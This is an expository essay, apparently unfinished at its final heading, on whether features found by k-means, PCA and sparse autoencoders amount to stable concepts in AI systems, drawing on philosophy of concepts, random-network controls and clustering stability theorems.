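# Do Unsupervised Features Give AI Systems Stable Concepts for Reasoning and Transfer?

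## How features are found without labels

Unsupervised feature learning looks for structure in data without labels. A procedure given photographs, for example, receives only the numbers that encode each image, with no label saying that one shows a dog and another a car. It returns a simpler set of units for describing the data, such as groups, axes or recurring patterns, which researchers call features. Researchers also apply these procedures to the internal activity of AI systems, where the features can also be interpreted as the system's concepts, the units it reasons with. That interpretation could fail if the features change when the procedure is run again, if the system reaches its answers without them, or if they do not carry over to new tasks and other systems.

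Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because testing shows only how a model behaves on the inputs somebody tried. To cover the remaining inputs, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes to "identify and enumerate over all features" in a model, then make claims about all of them. For deception, the claim would be that no feature related to it takes part in certain specified computations. The proposal does not rely on finding no such feature at all, since a model that represents the world has to represent deceit too. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, wanted to be able to claim that "a model will never lie", and called the route through a complete set of features vague and highly speculative.

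Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that the hope of finding a complete list of features seems to assume the network has a single objective decomposition. When they ran one method repeatedly, many of the features differed between runs. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the strong versions of this single-decomposition assumption are probably untrue. How much the objection matters depends on what the methods compute.

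### Activations as points in space

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a few million tokens of text produce a cloud of these points.

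Clustering, principal component analysis and sparse coding each replace a point x with an approximation x̂ built from features, so a single measure can score all of them. Explained variance (EV) is the share of the data's total squared variation that the approximations reproduce:

EV = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean of the data, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and both sums run over all the points. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the features do no better than guessing the mean. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports the fraction on the right, which is the error relative to guessing the mean, so the explained variance is one minus that fraction.

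Four points are enough to try the methods by hand: (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), the corners of a wide rectangle. Their mean is the origin, and each has squared length 100 + 1 = 101, so the total squared variation is 404.

### k-means clustering

In k-means clustering the analyst chooses a number of groups, k, and the method looks for k centres that minimise the summed squared distance from each point to its nearest centre:

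minimise Σ minⱼ ‖x − cⱼ‖²

The usual algorithm starts with k guessed centres, then alternates between assigning every point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its assigned points. Neither step can increase the total squared distance from points to their centres, so the procedure converges. Each cluster is a feature, and the approximation x̂ is the centre of x's cluster.

With k = 2, the best split of the rectangle separates left from right. The centres are (10, 0) and (−10, 0), every point lies at distance 1 from its centre, and the total error is 4. The explained variance is 1 − 4/404, or 100/101.

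The algorithm does not always find that split. If it starts with its centres on the two right-hand corners, the upper left corner is slightly nearer to the upper centre (squared distance 400 against 404), and the lower left corner is nearer to the lower one. The centres move to (0, 1) and (0, −1), no point changes groups, and the algorithm stops with a total error of 400 and an explained variance of about 1%. Two of the six possible pairs of starting corners lead to this result. Analysts therefore run k-means from several starting positions and keep the result with the lowest error.

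### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions in the data instead of groups. The first component is the unit vector v along which the data vary most, so it maximises the average of (v · (x − x̄))². Each later component is perpendicular to the earlier ones and, as *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes* explains, captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. The components can be computed directly as the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. The fraction of variance explained by the first J components is the sum of their eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

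Maximising variance is the same as minimising reconstruction error. By Pythagoras, a centred point's squared length equals the squared length of its projection onto the chosen directions plus its squared reconstruction error. The point's squared length is fixed, so a larger projection means a smaller error.

For the rectangle, the variance along a direction at angle θ to the horizontal is 100 cos²θ + sin²θ. This is greatest at θ = 0, where it equals 100, so the first component is the horizontal axis. It explains 100/101 of the variance, and the vertical axis explains the remaining 1/101.

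One component and two clusters thus have the same score and even yield the same approximations, since both replace every corner with (10, 0) or (−10, 0). But they are different kinds of feature. The clusters would place a new point at (3, 0) on the right and approximate it by (10, 0), while the component would record it as 3 on a continuous scale. Explained variance on the original four points can therefore mislead, because it is the same whether the feature is a category or a scale.

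In d dimensions, PCA returns at most d components, and a typical activation has a nonzero amount of nearly all of them. This limits its use on neural networks because it cannot describe a large set of properties when only a few are present at a time.

### Sparse coding

Sparse coding can. It approximates each point as an offset b plus a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

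The directions d₁ to dₙ are the features, and the weights z₁ to zₙ are their strengths for this point. The method adjusts both so as to keep the reconstruction error small while few strengths differ from zero. One version imposes a hard limit of k active features. Another adds a penalty to the error:

minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. The directions must have a fixed length, normally 1, because otherwise lengthening them and shrinking the strengths would reduce the penalty. n can exceed the number of dimensions, and in practice it is often many times larger.

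The approach comes from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) trained a sparse code on natural images. The code accounted for the response properties of cells in the visual cortex, which principal components of image patches had failed to match.

For the rectangle, a dictionary can consist of the horizontal and vertical axes. The corner (10, 1) is then 10 units of the first direction plus 1 unit of the second, and the reconstruction is exact. If only one feature can be active per point, the code keeps only the horizontal part, so the error per point is 1 and the explained variance is again 100/101.

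The rectangle's diagonals give a sparser answer than the axes, though. Each corner lies on a diagonal, so a dictionary made of the two diagonals rebuilds every corner exactly with one active feature, provided that strengths may be negative. The penalty is also lower, because the summed strengths per corner are √101, or about 10.05, on the diagonals and 11 on the axes. A person would probably describe the rectangle by width and height, but both are present at every corner, and sparse coding assumes that most features are absent most of the time. If the data were instead (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), where only one coordinate is ever active, the axes would be clearly sparser.

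### Sparse autoencoders

Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every point. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that search with one pass through a small network. Gao and colleagues write the standard version as an encoder and a decoder, here in simplified notation:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation, then multiplies the result by the matrix E. Each row of E is a template for one feature, so the multiplication measures how well the activation matches each template. The bias a sets a threshold for each feature, and the ReLU turns negative results into zeros. This gives the sparse code z, which holds the strength of each feature. The decoder multiplies each strength by the matching column of D, the dictionary, then sums the results and adds b back. Training adjusts E, D, a and b together to lower the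 penalised error given above, averaged over a very large number of activations.

Because the ReLU rules out negative strengths, an SAE that describes the rectangle by its axes needs four features: right, left, up and down. For the corner (10, 1), with both biases at zero, the four templates give 10, −10, 1 and −1. The ReLU leaves 10, 0, 1 and 0, and the decoder returns (10, 1).

The penalty has a side effect that the same corner makes visible. With directions at right angles, the strength that minimises (10 − z)² + λz is not 10 but 10 − λ/2. Every active feature comes out too weak by the same amount, and once λ reaches 2 the feature of strength 1 disappears. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a different encoder, TopK:

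z = TopK(E(x − b))

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets all others to zero. The training loss is just the reconstruction error, and the researcher sets the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. In one set of experiments, TopK reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version at equal sparsity, and the gap grew with the size of the dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) use five designs, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

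*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for preferring an SAE to the stronger algorithms of classical sparse coding. The first is that an SAE scales to large datasets, such as the 8 billion activations used in the paper. The second is that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot read. No efficient general algorithm is known for finding the sparsest code exactly, and the network certainly does not solve that problem on every token. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as one of the network's own layers, so the network could plausibly read whatever the encoder can. This is a reason to take the features seriously, but it does not show that the network uses them.

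The dictionaries have become very large. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model whose activation had 512 numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. At such sizes, many features stop activating during training, up to 90% of the dictionary without countermeasures. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% in their largest dictionary, partly by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and partly by adding a loss term that trains inactive features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

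### Why the dictionary is larger than the space

It may seem odd to look for 131,072 directions in a space of 512 dimensions. The justification is the hypothesis of superposition, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. (In this hypothesis "feature" means a property that the network itself represents, whether or not any method has found it.)

A space of m dimensions holds only m mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage and colleagues note that the number of almost perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with m, which leaves room for more features than dimensions. These directions overlap slightly, so an active feature causes interference by making others appear slightly active. If features are rarely active, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, and a nonlinear function such as the ReLU can filter out the faint false signals.

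In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently present with probability p, and the network stores a single number h: +1 if only the first is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither or both are. Reading the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h) gives an error only when both are present. This readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 95% when p is 5% and 99% when p is 1%. A linear readout never explains more than 50%, however rare the features are, so recovering both features accurately requires both sparsity and the nonlinearity.

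Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn such arrangements through training alone. They generated artificial inputs with five features of differing importance and trained a small network to compress each input into two numbers and then reconstruct it, with a ReLU at the output. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the others, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a related experiment, a purely linear network kept only as many features as it had dimensions, regardless of sparsity.

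An SAE may not be able to read back features stored in this way. According to Shi and colleagues, sparse optimisation can succeed when the number of dimensions grows roughly in proportion to the number of simultaneously active features, whereas a single linear readout that must handle every combination of them needs nearly the square of that number. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, so the guarantees for sparse optimisation do not automatically extend to it.

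Researchers disagree about whether trained language models rely on superposition. The original evidence was that many neurons, the individual numbers in layers that apply a function such as the ReLU to each number separately, respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such mixing is weak evidence by itself, because it can arise without any overlap between feature directions. Shi and colleagues point out that two features on perpendicular axes become mixed across two neurons when the axes rotate by 45 degrees, though their directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost.

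Work from 2026 also suggests that neurons are less mixed than researchers had believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron responds to two questions that seem unrelated, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons provide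 as sparse a set of features as SAEs do.

These findings weaken the case for using oversized dictionaries on layers of neurons. They have less bearing on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a language model adds its output. Gao and colleagues took their activations from this stream. None of its coordinates has a special role, so a researcher cannot simply read the features off the individual numbers. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) also expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The superposition hypothesis remains plausible for the residual stream, but the support described here comes mostly from geometry and toy models, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far their toy results generalise to real networks.

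## What makes a feature a concept

The methods described so far choose features that reconstruct the data well, but philosophers and psychologists expect a concept to support sorting, inference and the combination of ideas. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science links sorting to inference with the example of someone who recognises an apple and therefore expects it to have a certain taste and to bruise if it falls. Shea's *Concepts* (2024) describes concepts as "recombinable elements" of deliberate thought. For example, the thought that birds fly combines a concept of birds with a concept of flying. A feature could support sorting, inference or recombination without supporting the other two.

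### Sorting

In the classical theory, a concept is a definition. For example, something is a bachelor if and only if it is an unmarried man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), there are few successful definitions of this kind, and "certainly none that are uncontroversial". Definitions also don't explain why people find apples more typical of fruit than plums and classify apples faster.

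Prototype theory, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, explains both. Something falls under a concept if it has enough of the concept's characteristic properties, and the more it has, the more typical it is. Rosch and Mervis reported in 1975 that people can reliably rate how well an item fits their idea of a category, and that these ratings predict performance in a number of tasks. A k-means cluster works in much the same way. Its centre serves as the prototype, and a point's distance from the centre measures how atypical the point is.

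Rosch also proposed that a system of categories should give the most information for the least cognitive effort. Sparse coding makes a similar tradeoff between low error and few active features. But her principles concern the categories that a culture forms, and she did not intend them as a model of how adult speakers process categories. By the same reasoning, a dictionary can describe the data efficiently even if a particular network does not compute with it.

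Similarity also sometimes gives the wrong answer. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, judge that it is still a dog. Clustering photographs by similarity would group it with the raccoons.

### Recombination

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that concepts are the parts of thoughts, as words are the parts of sentences. This would explain how people can think an unlimited number of thoughts, and why anyone who can think that Anna admires Ben can also think that Ben admires Anna. Gareth Evans made this kind of recombination a requirement for having concepts. Under his generality constraint, anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" must also be able to think "a is G" and "b is F". Suppose a child can think that the kettle is hot and that the dog is wet, but cannot think that the dog is hot. On Evans's view, the child has no concept of hot and may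 only be reacting to kettles.

Philosophers dispute how strong the constraint should be. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for the strong version and defends a weaker version. Even the strong version applies only within a reasonable range of combinations, so it doesn't require anyone to be able to think that the number seven is wet.

Prototypes combine badly. People picture a typical pet fish as brightly coloured, although neither the typical pet nor the typical fish is, and there is no prototype for chairs that someone bought on a Wednesday. Clusters combine even worse, because k-means puts each point in exactly one cluster, so no point can belong to both a "wet" cluster and a "rabbit" cluster.

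SAE features combine by addition in the decoder, but addition ignores order. The features for Anna, Ben and admiring have the same sum whether Anna admires Ben or Ben admires Anna. To distinguish these cases within one activation, a dictionary needs separate features for Anna as admirer and Anna as admired. (The network can also keep the names apart by storing them in the activations of different tokens.) But something else has to connect the separate features as being about the same Anna, and a list of active features does not reveal that connection.

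### Tracking or inference

Philosophers disagree mainly about what makes a concept the concept it is. According to conceptual atomism, which Fodor held and Prosser (2001) also defends, a concept has no internal structure, and its identity depends on its relation to the world rather than on the thinker's other concepts. Roughly, a concept is the concept of dogs because dogs cause it to occur. According to inferential role theories, a concept's identity comes from the inferences it is used in, such as the step from "this is a dog" to "this is an animal".

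Inferential role theories have trouble explaining how people share concepts. Any two people hold different beliefs about dogs, and if all those beliefs help fix the concept, perhaps no two people have the same one. Atomism has trouble with cases like George Orwell and Eric Blair, who were the same man. A reader can wonder whether Orwell was Blair without wondering whether Orwell was Orwell, so two thoughts can track the same person and still differ. Molder (1999), in *Informational Atomism versus Inferential Role Semantics in Jerry Fodor's Concepts*, argues that Fodor's account leaves out the cognitive significance of concepts and that Fodor's case against inferential role is inconclusive.

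To decide whether an SAE feature that is active on text about dogs is a concept, an atomist would ask whether mentions of dogs reliably activate it, and whether tracking mentions in text amounts to tracking dogs. An inferential role theorist would examine the later layers to see whether the feature makes the network more likely to treat the text's subject as an animal. A cluster of dog photographs could meet the atomist's tracking requirement, but it has no inferential role unless some system takes the cluster as an input. Fodor, an atomist, also required concepts to combine and to act as causes in mental processes.

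Some philosophers think a concept is an ability rather than an internal item. On this view, having the concept of a cat means, for instance, being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Pluralists think a concept has several kinds of structure, each suited to a different job. Eliminativists such as Edouard Machery go further and would drop the notion of a concept, because prototypes, theories and the other things called concepts have too little in common. If pluralists or eliminativists are right, reporting which jobs a feature does is more informative than settling whether it is a concept.

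### Five working tests

These theories suggest five tests for a feature:

1. Repeated runs of the method return it. People share concepts and keep them over time, so a feature that turns up once is a poor candidate. A failure here may lie with the method, though, and not with the network.
2. It covers all its instances. A feature that stands for dogs should be active for every dog and for nothing else, and features can miss some of their instances.
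3. It combines with other features, over a reasonable range, to represent things that the system has not met before.
4. The system uses it. Researchers check this by changing the feature inside the network and observing the effect on the output.
5. It works beyond the data it came from. Parab (2026), in *Towards a universal language of concepts*, cites evidence that children as young as three can learn a new word from a single example.

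The views differ in which of these they need.

| View | Repetition | Coverage | Combination | Use | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype theory | Helpful | Needed, by degrees | Not needed | Only in sorting | Needed |
| Fodor's atomism | The same content, in any direction | A reliable link | Needed | Some causal role | Needed |
| Inferential role | The same inferences | Not needed | Needed | The right inferences | Needed for the inferences |
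| Abilities | Not needed | By the whole system | No clear account | By the whole system | Needed |

An inferential role theory need not require coverage, because people often reason with concepts they apply badly. Someone may know that elms are trees that lose their leaves in winter, yet be unable to pick one out in a park.

The first column is the most relevant to the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found between runs of the same method. An atomist can accept two runs returning different directions, provided that both directions track the same thing. The disagreement matters even less on the abilities view, because a network may be able to tell cats from dogs whichever dictionary a researcher fits to it. Unstable features are most damaging to the claim that a particular list of directions is the network's set of concepts.

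### Three simple cases

A basic thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and, below a set temperature, closes the heating circuit. Every copy from the factory works the same way. The strip responds whenever its surroundings are cold, the heating depends on it, and it works in rooms the manufacturer never saw. It lacks only the ability to combine with other representations. The thermostat has no others, so it cannot represent that the kitchen is cold and the bedroom is not. Under a theory that required only tracking and use, the thermostat would still have a concept of cold.

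Suppose that k-means, run on a network's activations for photographs, returns a cluster of cats, rabbits and bears, and someone labels it "furry animals". The labels "furry things" and "mammals" fit equally well. Photographs of a fur hat and a dolphin would help to decide between them, since the hat belongs in the cluster if it stands for fur and the dolphin belongs if it stands for mammals. Another starting position, or another choice of k, might split off the bears. The network never receives the cluster number, so it cannot use the cluster itself, although it may well use the differences between activations that produced the cluster. A prototype theorist could still accept the cluster as a concept as long as new photographs of furry animals fall into it.

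An SAE feature that is active only on semicolons may do best of the three, although it looks like a weak candidate. It can easily cover every instance, because all the instances are the same character. It can be active alongside other features, and it will work on any text that contains semicolons. Using it would also help a language model predict text, because a semicolon changes what is likely to come next in prose and code. If the feature passes, it is a concept of the semicolon. Triviality does not count against a feature in these tests, so a large number of passing features would not by itself show that a network has concepts of anything beyond the characters on the page.

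### Concepts that an observer reads in

A person named the cluster of furry animals. Daniel Dennett described a related problem in philosophy. One can sensibly say that a chess program thinks it should bring its queen out early, because the description fits its behaviour, even if nothing in the program represents that rule. A feature does exist inside the system, but its meaning may come entirely from whoever labelled it.

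Researchers who build interpretable classifiers often define a concept partly by whether people can understand it. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) defines concepts as abstract entities that humans can understand, that many data samples share, and that are directly relevant to the prediction. The survey adds that unsupervised methods leave people to work out for themselves what each learned concept means.

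In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) require concepts to capture key features of the input, support good performance on the task, and correspond to something humans understand. They tested the last requirement partly through a study in which 72 participants chose the image that best represented a concept, spotted an intruder among images of the concept, and named the concept. Such a study measures what people can recognise, but a system could rely heavily on a feature that nobody can name. That feature would fail the last requirement while passing all five tests. In their classifier, the prediction is a weighted sum of the concept scores, so the system uses its concepts by construction. Fitting an SAE to a finished network does not guarantee that the network uses the SAE's features.

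### Labels for features of random networks

Large dictionaries have too many features for people to label, so researchers have a language model read passages on which a feature is active and write a description of the feature. A language model then predicts from the description where the feature is active in other passages, and the accuracy of these predictions serves as the feature's interpretability score.

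In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this score depends on the network having learned anything. They used the Pythia family of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three versions that had random weights. The first was the model before any training. In the second, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced all the trained weights. The third was the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers a model first uses to represent each token. As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, drawing a new random embedding every time a token occurred.

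For each version, they trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens of text, 32 active features per token and a dictionary 64 times as large as the activation. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described each feature, then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged which markings matched the feature's activity. At every model size, the random networks scored far closer to the trained network than to the control. Standard measures of SAE quality showed broadly the same pattern. In contrast, earlier comparisons by Bricken and colleagues, and by Karvonen and colleagues on networks for board games, had distinguished trained networks from random ones.

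The examples help explain the result. In an untrained network, one feature was most active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. In a fully randomised network, another responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and the language model described the feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Labels for the trained network could be just as loose. One label listed hyphens, commas, prepositions and determiners, while the feature's strongest examples included "in JDK" (JDK is a programming toolkit) and fragments of a file path.

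A random network can yield such features because it treats the same token consistently. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse code z, so an SAE can still find whatever structure the text had. Scores are low in the control, where a token has no consistent embedding. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that random networks may make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

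They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. To look for a difference, they measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over the vocabulary. If a share pₜ of the activity falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

which is 0 bits for a feature that is active on one token only and 3 bits for a feature spread evenly over eight. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.) In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random ones it tended to stay low. Only the trained networks had features that were both spread over many tokens and well described by their labels. Such features are better candidates for abstract concepts, though even they may play no part in the network's reasoning.

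The random networks also pose a problem for theories of concepts. The "trainers" feature tracks its word reliably, would work on new text, and affects the numbers in later layers. But those layers are random too, so nothing sensible follows from the feature. If reliable tracking and some causal effect were enough to make a feature a concept, an untrained network would have thousands of concepts. An inferential role theory avoids this conclusion directly, but an atomist has to say more about which causal roles count.

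In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Labels for these features predicted their activity with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE and 0.5 for guessing. This version also did at least as well as the ordinary SAE on a test of editing facts in the network.

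The constraint still leaves considerable room for learning. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, so a direction that starts perpendicular to a target can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. When the directions could not move, the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for ordinary SAEs. Single features from these fixed random directions could still predict labelled properties, such as the topic of a text, about as well as ordinary features. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any property by chance. A plausible label or a match with one property is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a concept, unless the feature clearly beats a random baseline.

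### Conflict between features and human concepts

The five tests do not check whether a feature has internal structure. Parab argues that a representation of concepts should be modular and abstract, allow for uncertainty, capture causal relations and be able to change over time. For instance, a child's concept of addition may at first cover only the natural numbers and later extend to all real numbers. Parab proposes computer programs as a format that meets all these requirements. An SAE feature meets few of them, since it is a single direction that stays fixed once training ends. An atomist would reply that a concept needs no parts, and that the relations can hold between concepts. Parab acknowledges that it is unclear which programs a learner should start with.

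The human concepts can also be at fault. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one to grow as the other shrinks, but on a round Earth, someone who descends into the ocean gets closer to both. The traveller lacks the concept of depth, which is needed to explain how both distances can shrink at once.

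Parisini and colleagues turn this into a measurement. Take two human concepts and one unsupervised feature, each a direction in the space of activations. Let Z be the similarity between the two concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to the feature. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁S₂)

Suppose Z = −0.4 and S₁ and S₂ are both −0.5. The concepts oppose each other, but the feature opposes both, which would suggest that they belong together. The product S₁S₂ is +0.25, so its sign differs from that of Z. The frustration of the pair is the largest absolute value of S₁S₂ among the frustrating features in the dictionary.

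To tie similarity to the task, Parisini and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the activations and worked out how its predictions respond to small changes near the boundary between its two answers. Two directions count as similar if they tend to push the prediction the same way. Across 50 simulations of a flat world and 50 of a round one, frustration on this measure was higher in the round world (p = 0.0054), while ordinary angles between the directions gave no clear difference (p = 0.118). In language and vision tasks, adding the missing concept to the model made its human concepts fit better with the unsupervised features.

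However, frustration is weaker than contradiction. Three arrows drawn 120 degrees apart on paper all point away from one another, so they meet the definition without being inconsistent. A feature's relevance also comes from the added classifier, which may not work the way the original network does. A feature that matches no human concept may still reveal a gap in the human vocabulary. But the score depends on the most frustrating feature in a learned dictionary, so it could change if another run learned different features.

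## When the data determine the features

Any measurement that uses a learned dictionary depends on whether another run would learn the same dictionary. Runs can differ because the search sometimes ends at a poor answer, as k-means did from some starting corners of the rectangle. Trying more starting positions solves that problem, but it doesn't help when runs differ because several answers fit the data equally well.

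Features are identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions fix them, apart from trivial changes such as reordering. Stability is how consistently repeated runs return the same features. Neither guarantees that the features are true, in the sense of matching whatever generated the data. For example, a procedure that always puts all points in one cluster is perfectly stable but wrong whenever there are two groups. Features can also be useful without being identifiable. A courier firm could shorten its routes by dividing a round city into east and west or into north and south, even though the city's shape gives no reason to prefer either division.

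### Ties between equally good features

The smallest case is a square with corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). With k = 2, k-means can separate left from right, which puts the centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Every corner is then at distance 1 from its centre, so the total squared error is 4. Separating top from bottom also gives 4. These are the only two best answers, since separating one corner from the other three gives about 5.3 and pairing opposite corners gives 8.

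PCA has infinitely many solutions when the data consist of two uncorrelated variables, each with variance 1. The variance along a direction at angle θ is cos²θ + sin²θ, which is 1 at every angle. Any two perpendicular directions are therefore valid components, and each explains half the variance. Software still returns one pair, but which pair it returns depends on rounding or random variation in the sample.

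Exact ties are rare in real data, but near ties cause similar trouble. Stretching the square slightly, so that its corners are (±1.1, ±1), gives variances of 1.21 and 1 and makes the first component horizontal. If a finite sample happens to add a covariance of 0.1 between the coordinates, the first component turns by about 22 degrees. The same error turns it by less than 0.06 degrees in the rectangle, where the variances are 100 and 1.

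The Davis–Kahan theorem generalises this. In one common form, it states that

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gap

Here θ is the angle between the true component and the estimated one, and ‖E‖ is the size of the error in the covariance matrix, measured by the most that error can stretch a vector of length 1. The gap is the distance from the component's eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue. If the gap is less than 2‖E‖, the bound exceeds 1 and doesn't limit the angle.

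Even then, the data may determine a subspace. If the square's points also have a third coordinate with a variance of only 0.01, the first two components can still point anywhere in the plane of the square, but the large gap between the variances of 1 and 0.01 fixes the plane. Two runs could therefore find the same subspace without having any direction in common.

### Stable clusters can be wrong

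Analysts often use stability to choose the number of clusters, k. They cluster several samples of the data and keep the k for which the results agree best. They reason that too large a k splits real clusters at random and too small a k merges them at random. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) showed that this reasoning often fails.

The disagreement between two clusterings is the chance that a random pair of points is together in one and apart in the other. On the square with k = 2, small imbalances between the corners determine which of two splits is chosen in a large sample, so two samples give different splits half the time. The two splits treat half of all pairs differently, so the average disagreement is 1/4, and collecting more data does not reduce it.

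Their main theorem assumes an algorithm that finds the best clustering of each sample and approaches the best possible score as samples grow. The disagreement then shrinks to zero if the whole distribution has a unique best clustering, but persists if it has several that are mirror images or rotations of one another. Ben-David, Pál and Simon later settled the main open question in *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, showing that the number of optimal solutions alone determines whether k-means is stable.

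A unique optimum may not be sensible. If points are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, the data contain no clusters, but the best k-means solution for any k cuts the interval into k equal pieces. Because this solution is unique, k-means is stable for every k.

Ben-David and colleagues also considered points spread evenly over two separate intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With k = 3, one interval has to be cut in half, and the result is unstable because cutting either one is equally good. But if the right-hand interval holds slightly more of the points, cutting that one is better, and k = 3 becomes stable even though the data still have two obvious groups. Most real data are not perfectly symmetric, so stability in large samples will usually be weak evidence about whether k is right.

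Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) found that, for finite samples, the amount of data near the cluster boundaries limits how much clusterings of different samples can disagree. Clusters with few points near their edges are therefore stable, but stable clusters don't always have empty space between them.

### Axioms that no clustering method satisfies

The best clustering also depends on the rule that defines "best". Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered functions that take the distances between points and return a partition. Three properties seem reasonable:

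- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the clusters.
- Richness: every possible partition of the points results from some set of distances.
- Consistency: shrinking distances within clusters and stretching distances between clusters does not change the clusters.

No clustering function has all three properties. By richness, some set of distances A puts every point in its own cluster, and another set B puts all the points in one cluster. If we multiply B by a large enough number, every distance in it exceeds the corresponding distance in A, and by scale invariance all the points remain in one cluster. But we can also get these larger distances by stretching the distances between clusters in A, so consistency requires every point to stay in its own cluster, which is a contradiction.

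A clustering method can satisfy any two of the three properties. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, which keeps joining the two closest groups until a stopping rule applies. Stopping at a fixed number of clusters violates only richness. Stopping at a fixed distance violates only scale invariance, so the clusters may change when someone converts metres to centimetres. Stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates only consistency.

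The three rules can cluster the same points differently, even when each rule has only one answer. Identifiability therefore always depends on assumptions, which need separate justification.

### Independent factors

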